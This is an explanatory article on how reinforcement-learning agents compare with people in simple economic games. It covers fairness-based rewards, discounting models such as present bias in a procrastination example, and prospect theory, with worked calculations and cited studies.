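# Modelling subrational human behaviour in games with learned agents

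## What do people do in simple games, and what does a reinforcement-learning agent do?

Research on modelling human behaviour with learned agents draws on experimental economics and machine learning. It aims to build computer programs that bargain, trade or share roughly as people would, so that researchers can simulate thousands of encounters where recruiting people would be slow or expensive. Researchers usually build game-playing programs with reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring in larger total rewards. The simplest design sets the reward equal to the payoff, which is what a player earns under the rules of the game, usually money or points.

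Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent trained to maximise its own payoffs, people in laboratory games turn down money, give it to strangers, and stop reasoning after a step or two. Subrational behaviour is play that departs systematically from what would maximise the player's payoffs, though the player is not necessarily mistaken.

### The ultimatum game and two kinds of equilibrium

In the ultimatum game, two strangers have a sum of money to divide. The proposer names a split, and the responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed amounts; otherwise, both get nothing. The textbook solution works backwards from the last move. A responder who cares only about money prefers any positive amount to nothing, so a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest positive amount possible.

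Real proposers are far more generous. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4 per cent of the sum, with responders refusing 16.2 per cent of offers. Study averages ranged from 26 per cent in one Peruvian experiment to 51 per cent in a Japanese one. Larger sums made refusals rarer but had little effect on the share offered, which fell by less than six percentage points between the smallest stake and the largest, worth 17.6 per cent of a country's annual output per head. Refusals are concentrated among low offers. Most responders refuse a fifth of the sum or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of this game and a closely related one.

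The game also shows why one notion of equilibrium is not enough. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. A strategy is a complete plan, so the responder's must include an answer to every possible offer. Suppose the players are splitting $10 in whole dollars, the responder plans to accept $4 or more and refuse anything less, and the proposer offers $4. The proposer would get nothing by offering less, because the responder would refuse, and would keep less by offering more. The responder cannot gain either, because refusing the $4 would bring in nothing and changing the answer to an offer that is never made has no effect. These strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, and the same reasoning holds if $4 is replaced by any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $10.

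Most of these equilibria depend on a threat that a money-maximiser would not carry out, since a responder offered $1 would lose a dollar by refusing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players' strategies also form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points those strategies avoid. Only two outcomes in the $10 game meet this requirement. Either the proposer offers $1 and the responder accepts, or the proposer offers nothing and the responder, who is indifferent, accepts.

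### Three more games

The beauty contest is named after newspaper competitions, described by John Maynard Keynes, in which entrants try to pick the faces that other entrants will prefer. In the two-thirds version, everyone writes down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Two thirds of the average cannot exceed 67, so numbers above that make no sense. If everybody sees this, numbers above about 44 make no sense either, and the argument repeats until only 0 is left, which is the only Nash equilibrium.

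Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this contest with classroom groups of 15 to 18 people for a prize of 20 German marks. The average first guess was 36.73, which made the winning number about 25. Nobody chose 0, and a tenth of the guesses were above 67. Guesses dropped as the groups repeated the game and saw the results. In one session the median went from 35 to 17, then 9, then 3.

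In the public goods game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. Suppose four people have $10 each and the multiplier is 1.6. Each dollar contributed becomes $1.60 for the group, but the contributor gets back only 40 cents. If all four contribute everything, they end with $16 each, and if nobody contributes, they keep their $10. Someone who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything ends with $22. Contributing nothing therefore maximises a player's own money in any one round, and when the number of rounds is fixed and known, backward induction extends this result to every round.

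In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West assembled 237 such games with 17,940 participants. On average, people first contributed 49 per cent of what they had, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round.

The prisoner's dilemma gives each of two players a choice between cooperating and defecting. In one version from *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), two cooperators earn 51 points each and two defectors earn 39 each. When one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 63 and the cooperator 22. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. Suppose the same pair plays exactly eight rounds and both know it. No round follows the eighth, so both defect in it. Since round eight is then settled, nothing done in round seven can be rewarded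 or punished later, so both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so defecting in every round is the only subgame-perfect strategy.

Embrey and colleagues had people play this eight-round game up to 30 times, with a new partner each time. In the later repetitions, 88 per cent cooperated in the first round and 3 per cent in the last. Players gradually settled on cooperating until a chosen round, as long as their partner did too, and defecting from then on. The chosen round moved earlier with experience, but very slowly. Cooperation also depends heavily on the set-up. With a larger temptation to defect and only four rounds, first-round cooperation in the later repetitions was below 20 per cent. The human baseline in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) averaged 10 per cent cooperation in games of one and two rounds and 21 per cent in games of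 four. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gives a typical human range of 10 to 20 per cent for the final round, well above the 3 per cent of the practised players. A simulation that claims to match "human cooperation" therefore has to specify the game, the people who played it and how much practice they had.

### What a reinforcement-learning agent maximises

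The standard formal setting for reinforcement learning has a handful of parts. A state is a description of the situation the agent is in, for instance the round number and what both players did last time. In each state the agent picks an action. The transitions give the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action; in a game, the behaviour of the other players is folded into these probabilities. Each action also brings a reward. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

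r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ near 0 only the present counts. With γ near 1 a distant reward counts almost as much as an immediate one.

The Bellman equation turns this long sum into a relation between neighbouring states. The value of a state is what the best action there yields at once, plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, averaged over the possible next states:

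V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in that state, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′.

In a game simple enough to solve by hand, a child can take one candy now, which ends the game, or wait one step and get two. Taking the candy is worth 1. Waiting brings nothing at once but leads to a state worth 2, so it is worth 2γ, where γ is the discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.9 waits, because 1.8 is more than 1, and an agent with γ = 0.4 takes the candy, because 0.8 is less than 1. The two choices are worth the same at γ = 0.5. Unlike people, an agent that has solved the equation never plans to wait and then gives in. People's choices between gambles also depart from simple averaging, which is the subject of prospect theory.

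An agent usually starts without knowing the rewards or the transitions and has to learn from experience. In Q-learning, a widely used method, it keeps a table with an estimated value for each pair of state and action. After each move, it shifts the relevant entry part of the way towards the payoff just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. It usually chooses the action with the highest entry, but sometimes picks at random to learn about actions it would otherwise neglect. In self-play, the opponent is another learning copy, so the transitions keep changing as the opponent changes, and finding out where the pair ends up depends partly on running them.

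*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Q-learners with pairs of people in a prisoner's dilemma without a fixed last round. In the laboratory, the discount factor was the probability of another round. Unlike in the eight-round game, players cannot use backward induction because they have no known last round to reason from, and mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium for most of the payoffs and discount factors in the study. People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve combinations under the baseline learning settings, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest at a discount factor of 0.75 with an intermediate reward for mutual cooperation, where people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the algorithms 0.35 per cent.

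This result depends on how the algorithms are trained. When Kasberger and colleagues made them explore much more during training, the algorithms cooperated more often than people, by two to four percentage points, where cooperation was easiest to sustain. People and algorithms can also have similar average cooperation but respond quite differently to defection. People often used "grim trigger", which answers a single defection with permanent defection, while algorithms trained against one fixed partner almost never did.

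### Subrational by what standard?

In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed definitions of rationality across computer science, economics, philosophy and psychology and found no single one that serves every purpose. They also observed that a system can look irrational only because it is evaluated on something other than the goal it was trained for. The same applies to people in experiments. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 ends up $2 poorer, but Oosterbeek and colleagues describe a common interpretation that responders would rather forgo some money than accept unfair treatment. If so, they are competently pursuing what they want, and money is a poor measure of their success.

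Even when money is the measure, the best choice depends on what other people do. If more than half of responders refuse $2, a proposer who offers $2 earns less than $4 on average, whereas one who offers $4 and is certain to be accepted earns $6. Generous offers may therefore reflect fairness, fear of refusal or both, and the offers alone are not enough to tell which. A player who wrote down 0 in Nagel's first round would have followed the equilibrium and lost. In the easy eight-round dilemma, Embrey and colleagues estimated that the most profitable plan against the other participants was to first defect in round seven or eight at the beginning of a session, and in round five or six by the end. Defecting from the start, as the subgame-perfect solution requires, would have earned less.

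A player can depart from equilibrium and still maximise their payoff. Cooperating in the last round or refusing a positive offer in a one-shot game, however, loses money against any opponent, so these are clearer cases of subrational play.

### Random error and systematic deviation

People can miss the payoff-maximising choice through random error or systematic deviation. Random errors, such as slips of the hand, lapses of attention and guesses, follow no pattern. Systematic deviations go in a predictable direction that stays the same when the experiment is repeated. Adding noise to a payoff-maximising agent can imitate random error, but imitating a systematic deviation requires another change, such as a different reward or a different way of reasoning.

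Guesses in the beauty-contest game are systematic. When Nagel changed the target from two thirds of the average to one half, the mean first guess fell from about 37 to 27, whereas uniformly random guesses from 0 to 100 would average 50 under either rule. The guesses also clustered near 33 and 22, the numbers a player reaches by starting at 50 and multiplying by two thirds once or twice. Level-k models build on this pattern by assuming that a player thinks a fixed number of steps ahead from a naive starting guess.

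The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose moves at random, but people are too predictable. They tend to repeat a move that has just won and switch after a loss, and an opponent who notices this can exploit it. In the human data that Zheng and colleagues examined, 36 of 90 players showed a statistically significant link between the result of one round and their choice in the next.

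In the ultimatum game, refusing a small offer costs a player less than refusing a large one. If people make costly errors less often, an idea known as quantal response, then even players who want only money would refuse low offers more often than high ones. But these players would still choose the better option more often than the worse one, so such errors could not push refusals of a positive offer above one half. People refuse offers of a fifth or less more than half the time.

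Researchers disagree about why people contribute in public goods games. The money-maximising contribution is zero, the lowest possible, so every error looks like generosity. People choosing at random would give 50 per cent of their money on average, close to the 49 per cent that real groups give at first. Burton-Chellew and West examined ten games in which the multiplier was so high that giving everything was best for both the individual and the group. Participants still gave only 66 per cent at first, which altruism cannot explain, though confusion or spite could. In a further experiment, players did not know that other people were involved. They put virtual money into a "black box" and saw what came back. Where their own choices had the most influence on their payoffs, contributions fell from 46 to 15 per cent over 16 rounds, much as in an ordinary public goods game.

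Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attributed the decline instead to many people's preference for matching most, but not all, of what others give, which lowers the average over time. Estimates of the share of confused players range from about half in early studies to between 4 and 10 per cent in some later ones. The black-box result shows that a decline can occur without any social motive, but not that people who know they are in a group have none.

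Error and bias can also appear in the same data. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment in which people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robots, found that cognitive ability predicted how close a player came to optimal play, while non-cognitive differences predicted a persistent bias towards cooperation.

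## Why does an agent rewarded in money accept offers that people refuse?

Most people refuse an offer of $2 out of $10 in the ultimatum game. A reinforcement-learning agent rewarded in money learns to accept it, and following its training step by step shows how.

### Training on money alone

Suppose one Q-learner always proposes how to split $10 in whole dollars and another always responds. Each agent's reward is the money it earns. The responder's state is the offer, and its table has two entries for each offer, one for accepting and one for refusing. Because the game ends when the responder answers, there is no later reward to discount, and each entry tracks only the money its action has earned.

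Every entry starts at zero. Refusing pays nothing, so the entry for refusing stays at zero whatever the offer. When the responder first accepts $2, perhaps while choosing at random, the entry for accepting $2 rises above zero and stays higher than the entry for refusing it. The same happens with every other positive amount. The two entries stay equal only when the offer is $0.

The proposer earns more on average by offering little, even before the responder has learned anything. A responder that answers at random accepts half of all offers, so the proposer averages $2.50 from offering $5 and $4.50 from offering $1. Once the responder accepts every positive offer, the proposer earns $5 and $9 respectively. The responder gains nothing either way from an offer of zero, and such an offer beats offering $1 only if the responder accepts it more than nine times in ten. The pair therefore ends up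 at one of the two subgame-perfect outcomes, an accepted offer of $1 or of nothing, without either agent reasoning backwards from the last move.

Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, trained a proposer and a responder rewarded in money as a baseline for experiments with language models. The responder accepted any split, and the proposer learned to divide the money unfairly. Such training can be slow because the responder loses so little by refusing $1, and the proposer may keep making fair offers for a while.

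The argument also assumes that the players meet only once. In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two Q-learners played each other repeatedly, swapping roles and remembering the previous round. They could offer or demand 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the money. Agents that cared little about the future, or that quickly overwrote old experience, mostly settled on 30 per cent. Patient agents that updated slowly mostly settled on even splits, although their reward was still money. A responder that rejects anything below half loses money now but can raise later offers. The effect weakened as the low offer became less unfair. In one setting with patient agents, they chose the even split about 80 per cent of the time when the alternative was 25 per cent, and about half the time when it was 45 per cent. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*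 (2026) describes the same dependence on memory and patience among agents spread over a grid.

*Decoding fairness* concludes that this kind of learning is enough to explain fairness. That may be true when partners meet again. But refusing $2 from an anonymous stranger in a one-shot game brings no later benefit, so the explanation works only if people bring habits from repeated dealings into the laboratory.

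### The reward, the errors and the training partner

The reward explains only part of the mismatch. The agents also differ from people in two other ways, and each difference needs a separate fix.

The agent's reward leaves out some of what people care about. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) reviews the evidence and concludes that a large majority of people have some sort of social preference, meaning that they care about what others receive or how fairly others are treated. Someone who accepts $2 from a split they resent as unfair gains the money but also feels insulted, and the agent's reward includes only the money.

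Training also removes errors that lose money. A tired or confused person may refuse $2 by mistake, whereas a Q-learner that keeps updating will correct the mistake. Reinforcement learning is designed to do this. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) counts any shortfall from the value of the best available action as a loss. Putting errors back would produce some refusals, but quantal response alone would keep the refusal rate below one half.

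Changing the training partner mainly affects the proposer. For a responder rewarded in money, accepting $2 pays $2 whoever made the offer, so a different partner would not teach it to refuse. But a proposer that has learned to offer $1 to a money-maximiser will do badly with people, most of whom refuse such offers. If it trained against human responders instead, still with money as its reward, it would learn to offer more. People seem to adjust their offers in a similar way. *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (2013) cites an analysis in which human proposers matched their offers to the chances of acceptance so as to maximise their payoffs.

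Self-play has this problem in general. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in a balanced two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods are guaranteed to find a strategy that does not lose on average to any opponent. The guarantee fails once cooperation matters, even with unlimited computing power, because there may be countless workable conventions and people use only a few of them. The ultimatum game is not zero-sum, since a refusal destroys the whole $10.

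An earlier experiment showed this in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent entirely by self-play. An agent built from human data did extremely badly against six copies of it, and a single copy underperformed among six agents built from human data. The self-play agent's strategy, like offering $1, worked well among players who shared it.

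### Putting fairness into the reward

The obvious repair for the responder is a different reward. The best-known candidate comes from Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), which proposes that some people care about equity as well as money. For two players, the formula is

U = own payoff − a × max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − b × max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0)

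The weight a applies when the player is behind, and b applies when the player is ahead. Economists often call these weights envy and guilt. When both are zero, U equals the payoff.

Suppose the proposer offers s dollars out of 10, where s is less than 5. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 10 − s, which puts the responder behind by 10 − 2s. Accepting is therefore worth s − a(10 − 2s). Refusing leaves both players with nothing, so there is no gap and the value is 0. The responder should accept when

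s − a(10 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ 10a / (1 + 2a)

With a = 0.5, the threshold is $2.50. Accepting $2 is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, while accepting $3 is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. The threshold stays below $5 for any value of a, so even a very envious responder accepts an equal split.

If this formula replaces money as the responder's reward, nothing else in the Q-learning procedure has to change. The entry for accepting $2 falls towards −1, below the zero for refusing, so the responder learns to refuse. The proposer, still rewarded in money, gets nothing when it offers $2 and keeps $7 when it offers $3, so it learns to offer $3.

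People are not all equally envious, and Fehr and Schmidt allowed for this. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, give the four weights that they chose to match earlier ultimatum experiments. The formula turns each weight into a threshold:

| Envy weight a | Share of people | Lowest acceptable offer out of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | any positive amount |
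| 0.5 | 30% | $2.50 |
| 1 | 30% | $3.33 |
| 4 | 10% | $4.44 |

In such a population, 70 per cent of responders refuse $2, 40 per cent refuse $3 and 10 per cent refuse $4. A proposer who cares only about money earns $2.40 on average by offering $2, $4.20 by offering $3, $5.40 by offering $4 and $5 by offering half. The best offer is thus $4, or 40 per cent, close to the 40.4 per cent that Oosterbeek and colleagues found. This agreement is not strong evidence for the model, because the weights themselves came from ultimatum games. But the calculation does show that selfish proposers can make generous offers if they learn from responders like these.

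Replacing this population with one average agent loses most of the pattern. The mean of the four weights is 0.85, which gives a threshold of $3.15. An agent with that weight refuses every offer of $3 and accepts every offer of $4, whereas in the mixed population some agents accept each of these offers and others refuse it.

The average is also uncertain. Nunnari and Pozzi pooled 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles and found a mean envy weight of 0.467, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.302 to 0.642. The mean implies a threshold of $2.41, but the ends of the interval imply $1.88 and $2.81, so an agent at the lower end would take the $2. About 40 per cent of the envy estimates were zero or negative, so some groups of subjects showed no dislike of being behind.

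### Social preferences in deep reinforcement learning

Tables of values become impractical when there are too many states to list. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead, so agents can learn from input such as the picture on a screen. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) added the Fehr-Schmidt terms to agents of this kind in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Groups of five agents moved around a small two-dimensional world collecting apples, each worth 1. Because agents collected apples at different times, the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards gradually faded, and they let every agent see everyone's total.

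The agents played two games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and stops apples from growing, and an agent that leaves the orchard to clean the river earns nothing for it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and a patch that is picked bare never recovers. In both games, agents could also fine each other, which reduced the reward of the agent imposing the fine by 1 and that of its target by 50.

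Agents with ordinary rewards failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game, Cleanup or Harvest. Guilt solved the problem in Cleanup. When all five agents had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned, and the group collected far more. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent was enough to restrain the others. It fined those who took too much, though the fines wasted much of what the group gained.

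These agents model human fairness poorly in that they weight envy far more heavily relative to guilt than people do. Hughes and colleagues searched over many weights and got their best results with 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt, a ratio of 100 to 1. Nunnari and Pozzi's averages for people are 0.467 and 0.331, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. The envy and guilt terms also seem to help partly by signalling damage that would otherwise show up much later, since delaying them removed the benefit. That effect has more to do with how the algorithm learns than with what people want.

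A smaller test was closer to a laboratory economics experiment. Two agents sat in separate rooms, and one could press a button to send its remaining apples to the other. The selfish agent never pressed it, while the guilty agents did so significantly more often, even though they could only lose apples by it. When another button destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, envious agents pressed it although they gained nothing. Refusing $2 in the ultimatum game likewise reduces the other player's payoff without benefiting the person who refuses, but the study did not include that game.

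Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate the guilt weight from human data instead of searching for it. They used an existing experiment in which 40 participants chose between a safe payoff and a fifty-fifty lottery, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves, and regularly rated their happiness. The guilt weight, estimated at 1.118, was the extra drop in happiness after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. Mehta and Shah then trained pairs of agents on a similar task, with a penalty whenever a risky choice left the partner below the lottery's average payoff. Agents with no penalty chose the safe option 10.1 per cent of the time. A weight of 0.5 raised this to 15 per cent, a weight of 1 to 39.8 per cent and the fitted weight to 45.9 per cent. People chose the safe option 48.4 per cent of the time.

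The match is close, but the evidence behind it is weak. The fitted weight had a standard error of 7.39, more than six times the weight itself, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.44). The weight measures points of happiness per bad result, but the penalty uses it to multiply a shortfall in payoff, and there is no particular reason for one number to suit both. Each condition had only one training run, and the comparison with people used one average rate on the same task used to fit the weight.

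### Any fixed policy is optimal for some reward

Reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour, since a change of reward was enough to make the responder refuse $2. In fact, for any fixed policy that picks one action in each state, however strange, there is a reward that makes it the only optimal policy. One such reward is 1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and 0 whenever it takes another. Following the policy then earns 1 at every step, which is the maximum, and any departure earns less.

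A reward can make a policy that mixes actions optimal without ensuring that an agent learns it. Suppose a person refuses an offer of $2 seven times in ten. A reward that makes accepting and refusing equally good makes this policy optimal, but it also makes always accepting and always refusing optimal.

Coletta and colleagues object that a reward cannot generate human behaviour beyond what the reward itself reflects. The construction above is consistent with their objection. It produces the right behaviour only because somebody has already written down the right action for every state, so the reward is a copy of the policy in another format. A list of the offers that people accept out of $10 does not show which offers they would accept out of $100, let alone how they would play a public goods game.

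Fehr and Schmidt's more ambitious formula has two weights and makes a prediction for any game with money payoffs. They proposed it to explain bargaining, competitive markets and the punishment of free riders together. Some of its predictions hold up in new settings. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) studied a game in which a first player decides whether to trust a second, who can then share. If the second player dislikes being behind, doubling the first player's starting money should make sharing less attractive. When it was doubled, the rate of sharing fell from 44.1 to 20.3 per cent.

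Some of the formula's other predictions are wrong. It sets the acceptance threshold at a fixed share of the money, a quarter when a = 0.5, whether the players are dividing $10 or $10,000, but Oosterbeek and colleagues found that refusals become rarer as the sum grows. When one player simply decides how much to give another, the formula predicts a gift of nothing if b is below 0.5 and exactly half if b is above it, but Nunnari and Pozzi note that people usually choose something in between.

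The public goods game is a harder test. Suppose four players have $10 each, the multiplier is 1.6, and the other three contribute everything. If the fourth player keeps back one dollar, they gain 60 cents and end up a dollar ahead of each of the others. The group version of the formula averages these gaps, so being ahead lowers the player's utility by b, the guilt weight. The player therefore contributes only if b is at least 0.6. An agent with the average guilt weight of 0.331 gives nothing, and has even less reason to give when the others hold back. Real groups start by contributing about half. If Burton-Chellew and West are right that much of this is due to confusion, a fairness term should not predict it, but the agent would still be a poor model of how people play.

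A fairness term can also backfire when the players are unequal. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) ran Harvest with ten agents, five of which earned 0.5 per apple and five 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners incurred such heavy penalties for being behind that they stopped moving. Under a related method, which penalises each agent for straying from a target balance between its own reward and the average of the others, the low earners targeted the high earners and temporarily removed them from the game, which narrowed the gap. Demir and colleagues repaired this partly by judging each agent's earnings against its own past range, which made the agents more cooperative, but they did not test whether people compare themselves in that way.

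Fitting the weights again for each new game would hide such failures. Knowledge (XXG)'s encyclopedia article *Inequity aversion* notes that money-maximisation is a special case of the formula, with both weights at zero, so a version with free weights always fits the same data at least as well. A fair test fits the weights in one game and uses them to predict behaviour in another. Nunnari and Pozzi's results suggest that such predictions will often be difficult. Estimates of envy are larger in strategic games than in individual decisions, while estimates of guilt are smaller. Across studies that estimated both weights, the two were essentially uncorrelated, so a modeller can infer little about how a group reacts to being ahead from how it reacts to being behind.

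Some refusals may come from false beliefs about how the environment works, rather than from the reward. Coletta and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that such beliefs can cause subrational behaviour. A responder who wrongly expects to meet the proposer again might refuse $2 to secure a better offer next time. Adding an envy term to the agent's reward could reproduce the refusal, but the agent would keep refusing after someone explained the rules, whereas the person would stop. Which explanation is right also determines whether the refusal counts as a preference or a mistake.

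Economists have extended the formula, and Nunnari and Pozzi describe versions that add rewards for kindness and punishment for selfishness, a moral rule about what would happen if everyone acted alike, and a special dislike of losses. Each addition brings at least one more weight to estimate, and a reward with enough weights comes close to the list of actions it was supposed to replace. Terms for fairness also don't change how the agent values delayed or uncertain payoffs.

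## Why are human choices about delay and risk hard for the standard algorithm?

Replacing money with another reward changes what an agent is rewarded for at each step, but not how it combines rewards across steps. A standard agent multiplies each reward by the discount factor once for every step of delay, then averages over the possible outcomes. People depart from both parts of this rule. They plan to start a job tomorrow, then put it off when tomorrow comes. They also turn down good bets after a win and accept bad ones after a loss.

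### Exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Suppose someone can have $1 in t days or $1.10 a day later. An agent that discounts exponentially, with a daily discount factor of γ, values the dollar at γᵗ and the $1.10 at 1.1 × γᵗ⁺¹. The ratio of the second value to the first is 1.1γ, which does not depend on t. Whether the dollar comes today or in a year, the agent waits for the $1.10 if γ is above about 0.91 and takes the dollar if γ is below that. Bringing any two rewards closer by the same number of days multiplies both values by the same factor, so their order never changes.

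Many people's answers do depend on t. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, imagine a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million. If the stranger offered the same sums in 365 and 366 days, many would wait the extra day. Hyperbolic discounting fits this pattern, and Fedus and colleagues cite evidence for it in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons. It multiplies a reward t days away by

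1 / (1 + kt)

where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, a dollar now is worth 1 and $1.10 tomorrow is worth only 0.55. When the dollar is nine days away and the $1.10 is ten days away, both are worth 0.10, and at any greater distance the $1.10 is worth more. Someone who discounts like this will choose the $1.10 a month ahead and change their mind once the dollar is less than nine days away. Economists call this a preference reversal. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only rule based on delay from the present that never produces one.

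Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits to David Laibson, is a simpler approximation. It values a stream of rewards at

r₀ + β(δr₁ + δ²r₂ + δ³r₃ + …)

where δ works like an ordinary discount factor and β, the present-bias factor, shrinks everything that is not immediate. With β = 0.4 and δ = 1, a dollar today beats $1.10 tomorrow, which is worth 0.44. If both are in the future, the dollar is worth 0.40 and the $1.10 wins.

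Neither formula has settled parameter values. Coletta and colleagues note that people discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, and that parameter estimates differ between studies.

### A report due on day four

Coletta and colleagues adapted a problem from *Doing It Now or Later* (Rabin and O'Donoghue, 1999), partly to compare reinforcement learning with imitation of a language model's answers. A student has four days to write a report. Writing takes one day and means missing that day's film. The films get better, so the penalty for writing is 1 on day 1, 2 on day 2, 4 on day 3 and 7 on day 4. The finished report brings a reward of 14 on day 4, whichever day the student wrote it. An agent that does not discount writes on day 1, when the penalty is lowest, for a total of 13.

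Now give the student a present-bias factor of 0.4, with δ = 1. On day 1, writing immediately is worth −1 + 0.4 × 14 = 4.6, while writing on day 2 is worth 0.4 × (14 − 2) = 4.8. The same calculation for each day gives:

| Today | Write on day 1 | Write on day 2 | Write on day 3 | Write on day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Day 2 | – | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Day 3 | – | – | 1.6 | 2.8 |
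| Day 4 | – | – | – | 7.0 |

Economists call people naive if they do not foresee their own bias. A naive student picks the best plan in each row and expects to stick to it. On day 1 they plan to write on day 2, on day 2 they plan to write on day 3, and on day 3 they put it off until day 4, when they must write to meet the deadline.

A sophisticated student foresees the bias and works backwards. They know that on day 3 they would wait, because 2.8 is more than 1.6. On day 2 they would therefore be choosing between writing at once, worth 3.6, and finishing on day 4, worth 2.8, so they would write. On day 1 they know this and compare writing at once, worth 4.6, with writing on day 2, worth 4.8, so they wait and write on day 2.

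A stronger bias does not always cause more delay. With β = 0.2, a sophisticated student foresees that they would keep waiting on days 2 and 3. On day 1 they therefore compare writing now, worth 1.8, with finishing on day 4, worth 1.4, and they write on day 1. A naive student with the same bias still finishes on day 4.

Foresight can also make things worse. Rabin and O'Donoghue show that it reduces delay when an activity has an immediate cost, but leads people to act even earlier when the activity has an immediate reward. Suppose the student has one free cinema ticket instead of a report, the films on days 1 to 4 are worth 1, 2, 4 and 7, and β is again 0.4. An unbiased student waits for the best film. A naive student gives in on day 3, because 4 is more than 0.4 × 7. A sophisticated student expects to give in on day 3, and so would choose to go on day 2 rather than wait. Expecting that too,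 the student goes on day 1 and sees the worst film.

Real people may not fit these types neatly. *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination* (Cerrone and Lades, 2017) classified participants as naive, sophisticated or time-consistent and had them do a task on one of three dates. The sophisticated participants did it significantly later than the naive ones, the opposite of the prediction.

An agent can also finish late without breaking a plan. On day 1, an exponential agent with γ = 0.4 discounts the four costs to 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.45, so it plans to write on day 4 and does so. Any discount factor below about 0.52 gives this result, any higher one makes the agent write on day 1, and none makes day 2 or day 3 the best choice. Tuning the discount factor can therefore match the day a naive student finishes, but not the student's changing plans. If a teacher offered a binding deadline of day 2,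 the naive student would not object on day 1, since they expect to write on day 2 anyway, but the exponential agent would be worse off accepting.

The Bellman equation cannot produce the broken plan because it computes today's value from tomorrow's. This works with exponential discounting because today's agent and tomorrow's agent rank the later options the same way. But the naive student prefers, on day 1, writing on day 2 (worth 4.8) to writing on day 3 (worth 4.0). When day 2 comes, writing that day is worth only 3.6, so the student prefers to wait until day 3, which is still worth 4.0. Multiplying the day-2 values by a discount factor cannot reverse their order, so a Q-learner that carried them back to day 1 would use the wrong values.

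### Double or nothing

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes choices between gambles. It changes both the payoffs and the probabilities. People judge a payoff as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as what they had before they started playing. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a gain or loss of x dollars has the value

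v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss

The exponent makes the second $5 matter less than the first, and the factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. A weighting function then replaces each probability p with

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, a 1 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.055 and a 99 per cent chance about 0.91. These weights are enough for gambles with one non-zero outcome. With several outcomes, the 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, applies the function to the chance of doing at least that well or that badly.

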